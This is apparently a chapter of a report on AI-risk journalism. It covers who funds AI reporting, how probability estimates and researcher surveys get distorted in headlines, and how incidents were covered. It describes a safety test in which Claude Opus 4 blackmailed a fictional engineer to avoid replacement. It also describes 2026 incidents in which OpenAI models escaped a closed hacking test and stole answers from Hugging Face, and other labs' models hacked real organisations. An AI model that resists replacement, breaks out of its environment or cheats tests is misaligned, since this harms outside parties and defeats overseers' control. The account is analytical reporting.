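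If Serazio is right that alarm about AI advertises the whole industry, Coxon's warning could raise the value of his OpenAI equity. However, he accused OpenAI by name, and the temporary ban he proposed would probably hurt the company if governments adopted it. The known facts count against a financial motive, but nobody can calculate whether he stood to gain or lose money overall without knowing the size of either holding. He did gain fame, and Gizmodo noted that he would have more job options than he had the week before. He told *WIRED* that he might become an independent commentator or join an auditing agency.

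Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who backed Coxon publicly, still worked at Anthropic and may well have had more to gain from its share sale than he did. Reporters who ask departing employees about their shares should also ask those who stay.

Warnings can also hurt the companies. After Coxon's posts, a presidential adviser wanted Anthropic's share sale delayed, and lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Given these reactions, it seems unlikely that the posts were meant to promote the sale.

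Bode would reply that large companies may welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors. This is possible, since a company worth $2 trillion can afford safety tests that would bankrupt a start-up. But a ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies first, so it makes little sense as a way to protect them. Reporters can test the charge by asking which rule a company supports and what that rule would cost the company and its smaller rivals. If critics treat both a company's support for regulation and its opposition as proof of a marketing plan, no evidence could contradict their theory.

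### The Tarbell Center

The most disputed money in AI journalism comes from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) describes the center as "close to the AI safety movement".

The Tarbell Center's main programme pays reporters to work in newsrooms. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work at a news organisation for nine, with a possible one-year extension. They earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000. Past hosts include CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. Tarbell also funds individual reporting projects, offers residencies to experienced writers and publishes Transformer, a news site about AI.

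In October 2026 the Tarbell Center added a much larger programme, which Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports aims to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton made with NPR, the American public radio network, and $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, an AI-drafted summary of Tani's report, puts Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years, which would be less than the *Machine Gods* grant alone.

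Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from people who worry about advanced AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent of it. The foundation gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and often ranks AI among the gravest dangers. Moskovitz signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave 8 percent, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause, gave about 1 percent.

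Crosson says two firewalls protect the journalism, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose told Tani that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer. His account is useful, but his new show has a $480,000 grant from Tarbell.

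### Does the money buy alarm?

The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But most of the stories it lists concern present harms, such as chatbots that encourage eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres. The stories closest to an extinction warning are about models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends. The review is much better evidence that fellows often write critically about AI than that they spread fear of extinction.

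The Examiner does not make the comparison needed to support even the milder charge. Allaham and colleagues found that around 40 percent of ordinary AI articles report some harm, so fellows' negative coverage could be attributed to the money only if they were noticeably more negative than their colleagues on the same desks. The Examiner also points out that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every newsroom a reason to print them.

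Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes a stronger argument, that Tarbell doesn't need to edit anyone's copy because it chooses whom to fund. A panel of judges scores the applications for reporting grants, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. The firewalls don't address this kind of influence, because an editor may be free to change every word of a story that would not exist if Tarbell hadn't chosen to fund it.

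Tarbell's own descriptions of its aims support this argument. On a fundraising page, the Tarbell Center said that newsrooms cover AI with too little urgency, partly because journalists are sceptical about its societal-scale risks. It wants reporters to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change. In another appeal to donors, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, it said that its grants pay for reporting on "current & future harms from frontier models", the inner workings of AI companies and lobbying. The newer fund's priorities are broader and include AI's "transformative potential" and its effects on jobs.

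Tarbell says it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But it also says on its fundraising page that journalists' scepticism comes largely from not having engaged deeply with the evidence. Selectors who believe that could mistake a well-informed sceptic for a badly informed applicant.

People within this world have raised the same problem. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an early 2025 personal post by a Tarbell employee, says that journalism can "helpfully steer AI development" but differs from advocacy because it starts from questions. It also criticizes many outlets for treating talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. A reader replied that making support for journalists depend on such views would be a huge mistake, and the employee conceded that the hype charge "is not baseless".

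The post also cites a colleague's estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full time, not counting Tarbell's fellows. Tarbell had 16 fellows that year, so by this estimate it paid for more than two-fifths of all full-time AI journalists. The estimate looks low, and it comes from an organisation that raises money by calling the field understaffed. Still, a funder can influence a small specialism much more easily than political or business news.

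Tarbell displays *Fortune*'s logo among those of its partner newsrooms, yet *Fortune* published Serazio's argument that extinction warnings are a sales pitch. The partnership evidently did not stop the magazine from running an attack on the warnings, although one commentary is weak evidence about its news reporting.

### The $7,600 article

Dossier's best-known figure is the average of more than $7,600 that it says Tarbell pays journalists "for every single article it bankrolls". Dossier attributes the figure to Tarbell's "own public accounting" but doesn't show the calculation.

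Tarbell's published totals make $7,600 a believable average for a *grant*, but they don't confirm it. Tarbell said on its fundraising page that it planned to distribute $350,000 in grants of $1,000 to $15,000 during 2025 and had already funded more than 25 projects. At $7,600 each, $350,000 would pay for 46 grants, and Abu-Fadel's total of $400,000 over four years would pay for about 53. But Abu-Fadel's total conflicts with the same fundraising page, which gives $400,000 as the amount Tarbell was distributing in a single year.

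"Per article" is also misleading. Tarbell describes its grants as support for reporting projects, including investigations that newsrooms cannot spare the staff for. A project can take months and produce more than one story. A freelance journalist who received $7,600 for half a year's work would not be making much money from AI fear. The fellowships and the new grants to newsrooms involve much larger sums, so critics who want to show influence would do better to examine those.

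### Other people's money

The Ford Foundation has paid to move coverage in another direction. The Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* records a grant of $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists, with the aim of turning policy debate towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Like Tarbell's funders, Ford has a view about which AI stories matter. An objection in principle to such funding applies to both, though the Ford grant is far smaller.

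AI companies fund journalism too, mainly to help newsrooms use AI. According to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), OpenAI doubled its support in September 2026 for a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Half of the new support was credits for OpenAI's own products. When OpenAI announced an earlier round with Microsoft, the institute's chief executive said the fellowships would help local newsrooms to "explore, implement and advocate for AI business solutions". In *Exploring emerging technologies*, the American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit news, thanked OpenAI for making the project's AI studio possible.

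| Funder and recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and others, to the Tarbell Center | About $26 million since 2022 | Reporting on AI companies, policy and harms |
| Ford Foundation, to the Pulitzer Center | $525,000, 2024–26 | Training journalists to cover "real-world" AI stories |
| OpenAI, to the Lenfest Institute | $10 million added in 2026, half in product credits | Helping local newsrooms to use AI |

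OpenAI's programmes do not pay anyone to write about OpenAI, so the conflict of interest is less direct than in Tarbell's case. But a local newspaper that depends on a company's software and money has a reason to cover that company less critically, and the word "advocate" is uncomfortable in a description of what newsrooms will do.

Advocates on both sides also reach the public without going through newsrooms. *The Washington Post* reported in 2026 that groups were paying online creators to spread warnings about AI. Nick Saraev, who sometimes covers AI on YouTube, commented on Tarbell's fundraising page that such content can make people take takeover risks seriously at a low cost per view, which might appeal to donors. The industry's allies have Leading the Future, a super-PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Tarbell's page lists it among the forms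 of industry influence that journalists should investigate. Journalists should investigate it, and they should examine the paid warnings in the same way, because viewers who see a favourite creator talk about extinction or the dangers of overregulation cannot judge the message properly without knowing who paid for it.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Some publishers sell their articles to AI companies, and others sue those companies for taking articles without permission. Either way, the publisher has a financial interest in a company its reporters cover. The Tow Center at Columbia University tracks these deals and lawsuits in Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*.

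Axios has a deal with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, explained the reasoning to the Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026: "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes." A month later, Axios was among the outlets that promoted Coxon's warning most strongly. Whether that coverage served OpenAI's interests depends on whether warnings advertise AI or hurt the companies that make it. Since the deal could explain either promoting the warning or playing it down, it is poor evidence of bias in this case. Readers of Axios's stories about OpenAI should still know about the deal.

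*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The lawsuit gives the newspaper a reason to present OpenAI as reckless, but Barakat's count showed that its reporters still quoted mostly people from the industry in the months that followed. As with Axios, any effect on coverage is hard to see, and the reporters may not have thought about the case at all. Disclosing the lawsuit lets readers consider whether it influenced the coverage, without requiring the newspaper to prove that it didn't.

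### What readers are told

Many American nonprofit newsrooms follow standards from the Institute for Nonprofit News. AJI, which publishes the news site NOTUS, has adopted a version that requires a firewall between coverage decisions and all sources of revenue. It allows donations for particular topics if the newsroom keeps control of the coverage, so a donor with strong opinions about AI could fund an "AI beat". Unsettled promises in its *Donor transparency policy*, adapted from the same source, to name everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year.

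Tarbell's threshold is higher, covering only donors who give more than $10,000. That rule would not, for example, have required it to name Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who directed a $10,000 donation to Tarbell through the funding platform Manifund. In recommending the donation, Hobbhahn wrote that several Tarbell journalists had approached him for articles and often asked better questions than their senior colleagues. He was thus a source for reporters whose funder he was supporting. The donation was public on Manifund, and Tarbell later returned, for an unrelated reason, all the money it had raised there.

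The funding notices readers see are often too short to be much use. Dossier quotes the line that appears under articles with Tarbell grants: "This story was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism." The line names the immediate funder, which some readers aren't told. But it leaves out where Tarbell gets its money, how much the story received and that Tarbell wants more urgent coverage of AI, so someone who has never heard of Tarbell learns almost nothing about the possible conflict of interest.

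NBC News did better when its Tarbell fellow reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute. According to the Washington Examiner, NBC disclosed that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and that the institute partly funded Tarbell. Readers could see that one of the story's alleged victims had helped pay for the reporter. Because "partly" doesn't indicate that the institute's share was only about 1 percent, the disclosure may have made this conflict look bigger than it was.

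Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states that the publication is "primarily funded by Coefficient Giving" and holds the view that AI may soon transform society and could pose large risks. It bans staff from owning shares in companies they cover and promises a disclosure whenever Transformer reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. The promise does not mention the many other organisations that Coefficient Giving supports, although a reporter who quotes one of them is quoting a source that shares Transformer's main funder. Transformer also says it will not disclose friendships. That is normal in journalism, but AI safety is a small field where reporters, researchers and donors can easily know each other socially.

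Gizmodo's article on Coxon opened with a notice that "Gizmodo may earn an affiliate commission" if readers buy something through its links, although the article reviewed no product. It didn't mention Coxon's OpenAI equity, which was relevant to the story. One more sentence would have been enough to disclose it: "Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares but says he still holds equity in OpenAI."

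## What happens to probabilities and test results on the way to a headline?

News stories about AI risk draw on experts' personal estimates, surveys of researchers and reports of AI systems' behavior in tests. The original documents usually state who made a claim, under what conditions and how confidently. A headline has room for about a dozen words, so an editor has to drop most of these details, and dropping the wrong one can change the claim.

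### One number, several catastrophes

A p(doom) is one person's degree of belief, since there are no past existential catastrophes from AI to count. Experts can differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The paper's survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so reporters shouldn't assume that an expert's number reflects close study of the question.

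The estimates that Axios listed in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation look comparable until one asks what each speaker was estimating.

| Speaker | Estimate | Event | Deadline given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "The risk" | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

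Hubinger may be much more pessimistic than Hinton, even though their estimates look similar. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent in every decade, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving each one, and the chance of extinction within 30 years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If all the danger instead falls in the next ten years, their figures mean nearly the same thing. The constant risk is only an assumption, but the example shows why a probability without a deadline can't be compared with one that has a deadline. Hubinger's "over 10%" is also a minimum, and a headline reading "10 percent" would present it as his best guess.

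Amodei's figure is the highest of the four, but it describes the vaguest event, one that doesn't have to involve any deaths. A reporter who ranked the four people by how likely they think extinction is would be guessing about at least two of them.

To convey the size of the risk, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. The comparison shows that a 10 percent risk, which can sound small, is far more than people accept when they fly.

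But a safety engineer's figure would rest on decades of flights and on tests of each part. Axios acknowledged in the same article that, inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The comparison also places the danger in a plane about to take off, when it lies in the next generation of AI models. Hubinger said the risk from current models was low, which readers could easily miss. In one respect the comparison is too mild, because people can't opt out of the risk from AI the way a nervous passenger can get off a plane.

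### How "could" becomes a deadline

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This describes what some people think is possible. If a writer leaves out who believes it, the sentence becomes a claim about AI, and if the writer also drops "could", it becomes a prediction that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), a physicist worries about what happens when others repeat such a warning as a date.

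Davila Montenegro points out that giving a date adds another claim. An AI system might have dangerous abilities by 2030 without anyone deploying it, and a deployed system might still fail to defeat the safeguards or to kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps can give the wrong answer, because the steps may be linked. If four steps each have a 50 percent chance and are independent, the chance of all four is about 6 percent. If the first step guarantees the others, the chance is 50 percent.

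The best-known headlines about Coxon kept the most important qualification, the word "could". In one of them, Axios reported that Anthropic insiders were warning that AI could kill all humans. Headlines about surveys have sometimes preserved qualifications less well.

### Do half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction?

One of the most repeated statistics about AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* calls it a "factoid" and traces its spread. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, wrote on his website that half of AI researchers believed in "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because humans could not control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in *Time*, citing a recent survey.

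The survey was the 2022 edition of one Katja Grace runs at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Her team contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 738 replied, or 17 percent. The team asked 162 of them the question about losing control, and the median answer was 10 percent, so Harris's "half of AI researchers" refers to about 81 people.

The article's criticism is only partly right. It gives the response rate as 4 percent, apparently by dividing 162 by 4,271. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that the surveys randomly assign versions of a question to respondents so that each person has fewer to answer. The other respondents didn't answer this version because they weren't asked it. A random 162 out of 738 can represent the 738 reasonably well, so the relevant response rate is 17 percent.

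The stronger objection is that Harris and Tegmark left out part of the question, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects machines to run the world while people live on could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey on a larger scale in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent.

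| Event in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

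Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The word "half" fits only the question about control, where the median was 10 percent, so at least half the answers were 10 percent or higher. Where the median was 5 percent, at least half the answers were 5 percent or lower. The 51 percent must therefore come from the control question. Since 661 people answered it, 51 percent is about 340 people.

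The median answer to the control question, in the second row, was twice the median in the first row, although its outcome can't be more probable. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the second outcome is one way of reaching the first. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording evidently affected the answers, perhaps because it gave respondents a specific story to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention another study with a far larger effect, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed nearly a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing examples of unlikely events and their odds.

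The choice between mean and median matters too. A reporter could truthfully write that the average estimate was 16 percent, but a minority of very high answers raised that average to more than three times the median.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* considered what would happen if they were three times as likely. If 20 percent of researchers were worried, they would then supply 43 percent of the replies. By the same arithmetic, the 51 percent could represent only about 26 percent of all the researchers contacted.

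Grace has good reasons to doubt that the bias was that large. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey. People who said they had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median answer, 5 percent, as everyone else. A smaller bias is still possible, but given this evidence, the wording is a more serious problem than the response rate.

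Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question, and the odd result for the control version gives that objection some support. The article's statement that half of respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more is a better one-line summary than Harris's. Grace says that readers should treat the answers as rough estimates. She thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they are strong enough evidence for that.

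In 2025 *The Times* ran the headline "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity", which Grace lists among her press coverage. The newspaper may have meant other experts, but the 2023 survey results don't support the headline. The typical researcher in that survey thought there was a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction, and 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

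Newer surveys haven't settled the matter. In October 2025 Grace described the results of a 2024 edition as "coming soon", and Davila Montenegro was still citing the 2023 answers in September 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the 2023 question at Harvard and found a median answer of about 50 percent before the event. But the respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which the study gives as a likely reason for the gap with the 2023 survey. A headline saying that "a Harvard study" found even odds of catastrophe would name the right university but wouldn't tell readers what experts think.

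### The engineer who did not exist

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a report on its safety tests. In one test, researchers gave the model the role of an assistant at an invented company and let it read the company's emails. The emails revealed that the company planned to replace the model and that the engineer responsible, who was also invented, was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him.

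Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, told *Fortune*'s readers in the summary below the headline that the test was fictional, but someone who saw only the headline would have thought the engineer and the affair were real. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* went further by replacing the fictional engineer with the people who built the model. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, reads like a general rule. Freespoke's *Anthropic's New AI Model Threatens Blackmail When Engineers Test Shutdown Scenarios* included the word "test", and its excerpt from the BBC article contains Anthropic's statement that such responses were "rare and difficult to elicit". Shein (2025), in the body of *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, accurately but awkwardly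 called it "simulated blackmail behavior".

Most of these headlines misled by omission. Newport, in *The Dangers of "Vibe Reporting" About AI*, describes the same fault in coverage of 16,000 job cuts at Amazon. Quartz implied that AI was replacing the workers without stating it, while CNBC reported that the company was removing management layers it had added during the pandemic. Newport thinks such writers deliberately create a mood. That is hard to know from the articles, and lack of space would explain many headlines equally well.

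A month later Anthropic published results for models from several companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 percent of the time, and that the lowest rate, for DeepSeek-R1, was 79 percent. These rates are shares of runs in a scenario that, as Davila Montenegro notes, deliberately restricted the harmless alternatives. They don't measure how often the models would use blackmail in ordinary use, so they need not contradict the company's earlier phrase "rare and difficult to elicit", though readers who remembered it might have thought they did.

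The artificial setting is still a poor reason to ignore the result. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed "far more" when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. He also quotes the company's admission that its prompts placed many important details next to each other, which may have made the models more likely to use them. An accurate report would mention both the finding and the admission.

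### Real break-ins

Unlike the blackmail test, the 2026 incidents involved real intrusions into outsiders' systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried it out. The company had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment, with safeguards reduced. The models found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them.

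This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Meta blamed a misconfiguration for a similar incident that it disclosed in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions.

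| Models | How they reached the internet | Does "escaped" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, which attacked Hugging Face | By exploiting a flaw in a closed environment | Yes |
| Anthropic's, in tests with an outside partner | Through a connection left open by mistake | No |
| Meta's, in a test by the same partner | Through a misconfiguration | No, on Meta's account |
| Anthropic's, in the UK government test | Through access the testers provided | No |

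The table also shows that a critic's explanation may fit one company's incidents better than another's. Melanie Mitchell attributed OpenAI's case to a route to the internet left open by accident, but judging by OpenAI's own account, that explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better.

Reporters given the same Anthropic document chose very different headlines. Fox Business used the plain verb "accessed" in *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The Associated Press used "hacked" in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), a verb that is nearly as plain and conveys better that nobody had authorised the access. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026)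 both reported an escape.

ABC also wrote that Anthropic had described its own models as having "broken out" of an isolated environment. Anthropic used those words about OpenAI's models and said that none of its own had deliberately tried to escape. Further down, ABC accurately quoted Anthropic's explanation that internet access had been available by mistake, which is evidence against the article's headline. Fortune (2026) blurred the same distinction when it wrote that the Claude models had exploited weaknesses in their test environments.

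Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, explained the difference in one line of a three-line summary, so lack of space doesn't explain its omission elsewhere. OpenAI's admission had come nine days earlier, and some writers probably fitted the new story to the old one. Google later confirmed hacks during a test that the same outside company ran, and a headline that Willison (2026) reproduces then announced the "First Known Breakout by Google's AI."

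Reporters can't rely only on following the company's document more closely, because the company may later revise its account. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had "believed" it was in a simulation, and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. Its researchers had rerun parts of the most serious incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model had mostly carried on attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It also disclosed a fourth incident.

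A reporter who stated in July that Claude mistook real companies for fictional ones was repeating an interpretation that favoured Anthropic and lasted six weeks. Writing "Anthropic says" would have been safer. The Fox Business headline needed no correction because it described what the models did and not what they believed. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) adopted the new account with similar confidence, even though Anthropic said that its evidence from inside the model was weak and an independent investigation had yet to report.

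### "Rogue", "scheme" and "want"

AI as Normal Technology's list of faults includes wording that implies AI tools act on their own. The usual objection is that such wording hides the people responsible. Two Engadget headlines use it, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) and *Anthropic says its AI models also hacked three organizations on their own* (Moon, 2026). "On their own" is true in that nobody told the models to attack those organisations, but people had told them to hack and had switched off the safeguards that might have stopped them.

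"Rogue" is worse because it suggests that a model abandoned its task. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* opened by adding Meta to the companies "with AI agents going rogue" and reported in the next paragraph that Meta blamed an inadvertent error. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) also put "going rogue" before the misconfiguration. On NPR, the presenter of Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) said AI had been "caught breaking into other people's computers", which suggests a repeat offender, although Meta had announced the incident itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both described models that pursued the assigned task much too far, which is nearly the opposite of disobeying.

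For that reason, banning all talk of goals would make the reporting less accurate. The headline of Toohey (2026), *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out*, attributes a purpose to the AI. OpenAI's report supports this, since the models looked for internet access to solve the test and stole the answers to cheat. If the purpose were left out, readers would not know why the models chose Hugging Face and might suppose that they wanted money or revenge. A version without goal language would need several sentences about training, instructions and outputs, and would probably explain less.

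Saying that an AI has goals also doesn't commit a reporter to the view that it has feelings. People say a chess program is trying to protect its queen, and this helps them predict its next move. Davila Montenegro similarly argues that, when considering risk, one can assess a system's behaviour and its consequences without deciding whether it has any inner experience.

The words need different amounts of evidence. Computer logs can establish that a model "accessed" or "hacked" a system. "To get the answers" needs evidence that the model's actions served that end, which OpenAI had. "Scheme" implies a hidden plan, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between models in its four incidents. OpenAI's case is less clear, because Fortune reported that its models had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge, though they may not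 have tried to hide it. "Believed" and "wanted" are the riskiest words, as Anthropic discovered with its own July report. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* described the model as "showing a mind of its own", an alarming phrase that gave no information about what the model had done.

### What an accurate sentence contains

A sentence that reports a probability should state who estimates it, what event they mean, by when, and on what basis. The basis is the easiest to forget. *Sincerity Wins The War* notes approvingly that CNN's Allison Morrow, covering Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, told readers that he "didn't cite any research or evidence" for the figure. A report of a test or incident should state the conditions instead of a deadline.

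All of this rarely fits in a headline, but it does fit in an opening paragraph:

- **A personal estimate:** "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. The figure is his own judgement."
- **A survey:** "More than half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Only 15 percent of those invited took part."
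- **A constructed test:** "Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair in a test that left it few other ways to avoid replacement."
- **A real incident:** "OpenAI's models broke out of a closed hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers, according to OpenAI, which had reduced their safeguards for the test."

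## When does a reporter stop being a neutral witness?

A neutral witness reports only what was seen, said or documented. A reporter can get every probability and test condition right and still depart from this role in four common ways: taking part in the events, stating a source's conclusion as fact, presenting separate events as one, and leaving out the accused party's side or an inconvenient document. Columnists and documentary makers may take part and take sides, but no journalist should present separate events as one, and anyone who accuses a company should find out what the company says.

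### A columnist and a chatbot

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, spent two hours talking to a chatbot that Microsoft was testing in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, wrote messages declaring love for Roose, disparaging his wife and begging for freedom from Microsoft's restraints. Roose wrote that he felt "deeply unsettled, even frightened, by this AI's emergent abilities".

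In *Mainstreaming AI*, a study of how journalists play with new technology, Foxman and Nieborg treat Roose's article as a model case. They see him as standing in for readers by trying something most people could not yet use. But they also think he seems to have constructed the turn of events to disturb his readers, and ask why he chose his prompts.

The word "constructed" is only partly right. Roose steered the conversation by asking about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide, and he told readers that he had pushed it out of its comfort zone. But he could not have scripted the chatbot's declaration of love, and Microsoft had not planned it. The *Times* also published the whole transcript, so anyone could check which question had led to which answer. If all journalists are actors in the stories they tell, as Magalhães and Smit hold, Roose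 at least let readers see his role.

Roose was a good witness to one fact, that a product Microsoft meant for the public could produce such text in a long, personal conversation. His fear was a fact about him, not evidence of what the software could do, and one conversation could not show how often the same thing would happen to other people. Within days, after Roose and other users had published exchanges like this, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, so the reporting had helped to change the product.

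Foxman and Nieborg argue that journalists can't avoid this kind of involvement. A film critic can watch, but a reporter has to play with a chatbot to explain it, because it does nothing until someone types. Foxman and Nieborg count experiment and make-believe as play. Playing makes journalists uncomfortable because they see their work as serious. One writer told Foxman that his job would not allow him to be an "entertainer". Technology desks also depend on secretive companies for early access, and many rely on freelancers or have only one or two reporters to cover every new invention. Foxman and Nieborg found the same discomfort in earlier coverage of video games and virtual reality. They conclude that reporters have made AI familiar without giving readers a good vocabulary for judging it.

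Their evidence is a set of selected examples, mostly from American print journalism in 2023, so it can't show how common the problem is. One example is a Vox explainer whose author mixed an account of how language models work with AI-generated pictures of astronauts celebrating Hanukkah on the moon. The author also pointed out that companies offer free versions of their products partly because users' play helps improve them. A reporter who plays with a chatbot may therefore also be testing it for the company.

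Playing with a product is a sensible way to find out what it is like to use. A reporter who wants to find out how it tends to behave would have to test it systematically, for example by running the same prompts twenty times, changing the wording and publishing the results. Neither method can show what a future system might do to humanity.

### "We are out of time, folks"

In early September 2026, just before Jacob Coxon's resignation, the *Los Angeles Times* published a column by Anita Chabria headlined "What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us." The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer attacked it claim by claim in flyingpenguin's *LA Times Reports AI as Today’s Satanic Panic*. He compares it to the satanic panic of the 1980s, when American therapists, prosecutors and reporters repeated one another's stories of satanic cults that abused and murdered children. In 1992 Kenneth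 Lanning of the FBI reported that hundreds of investigations had produced no physical evidence of any such organised cult.

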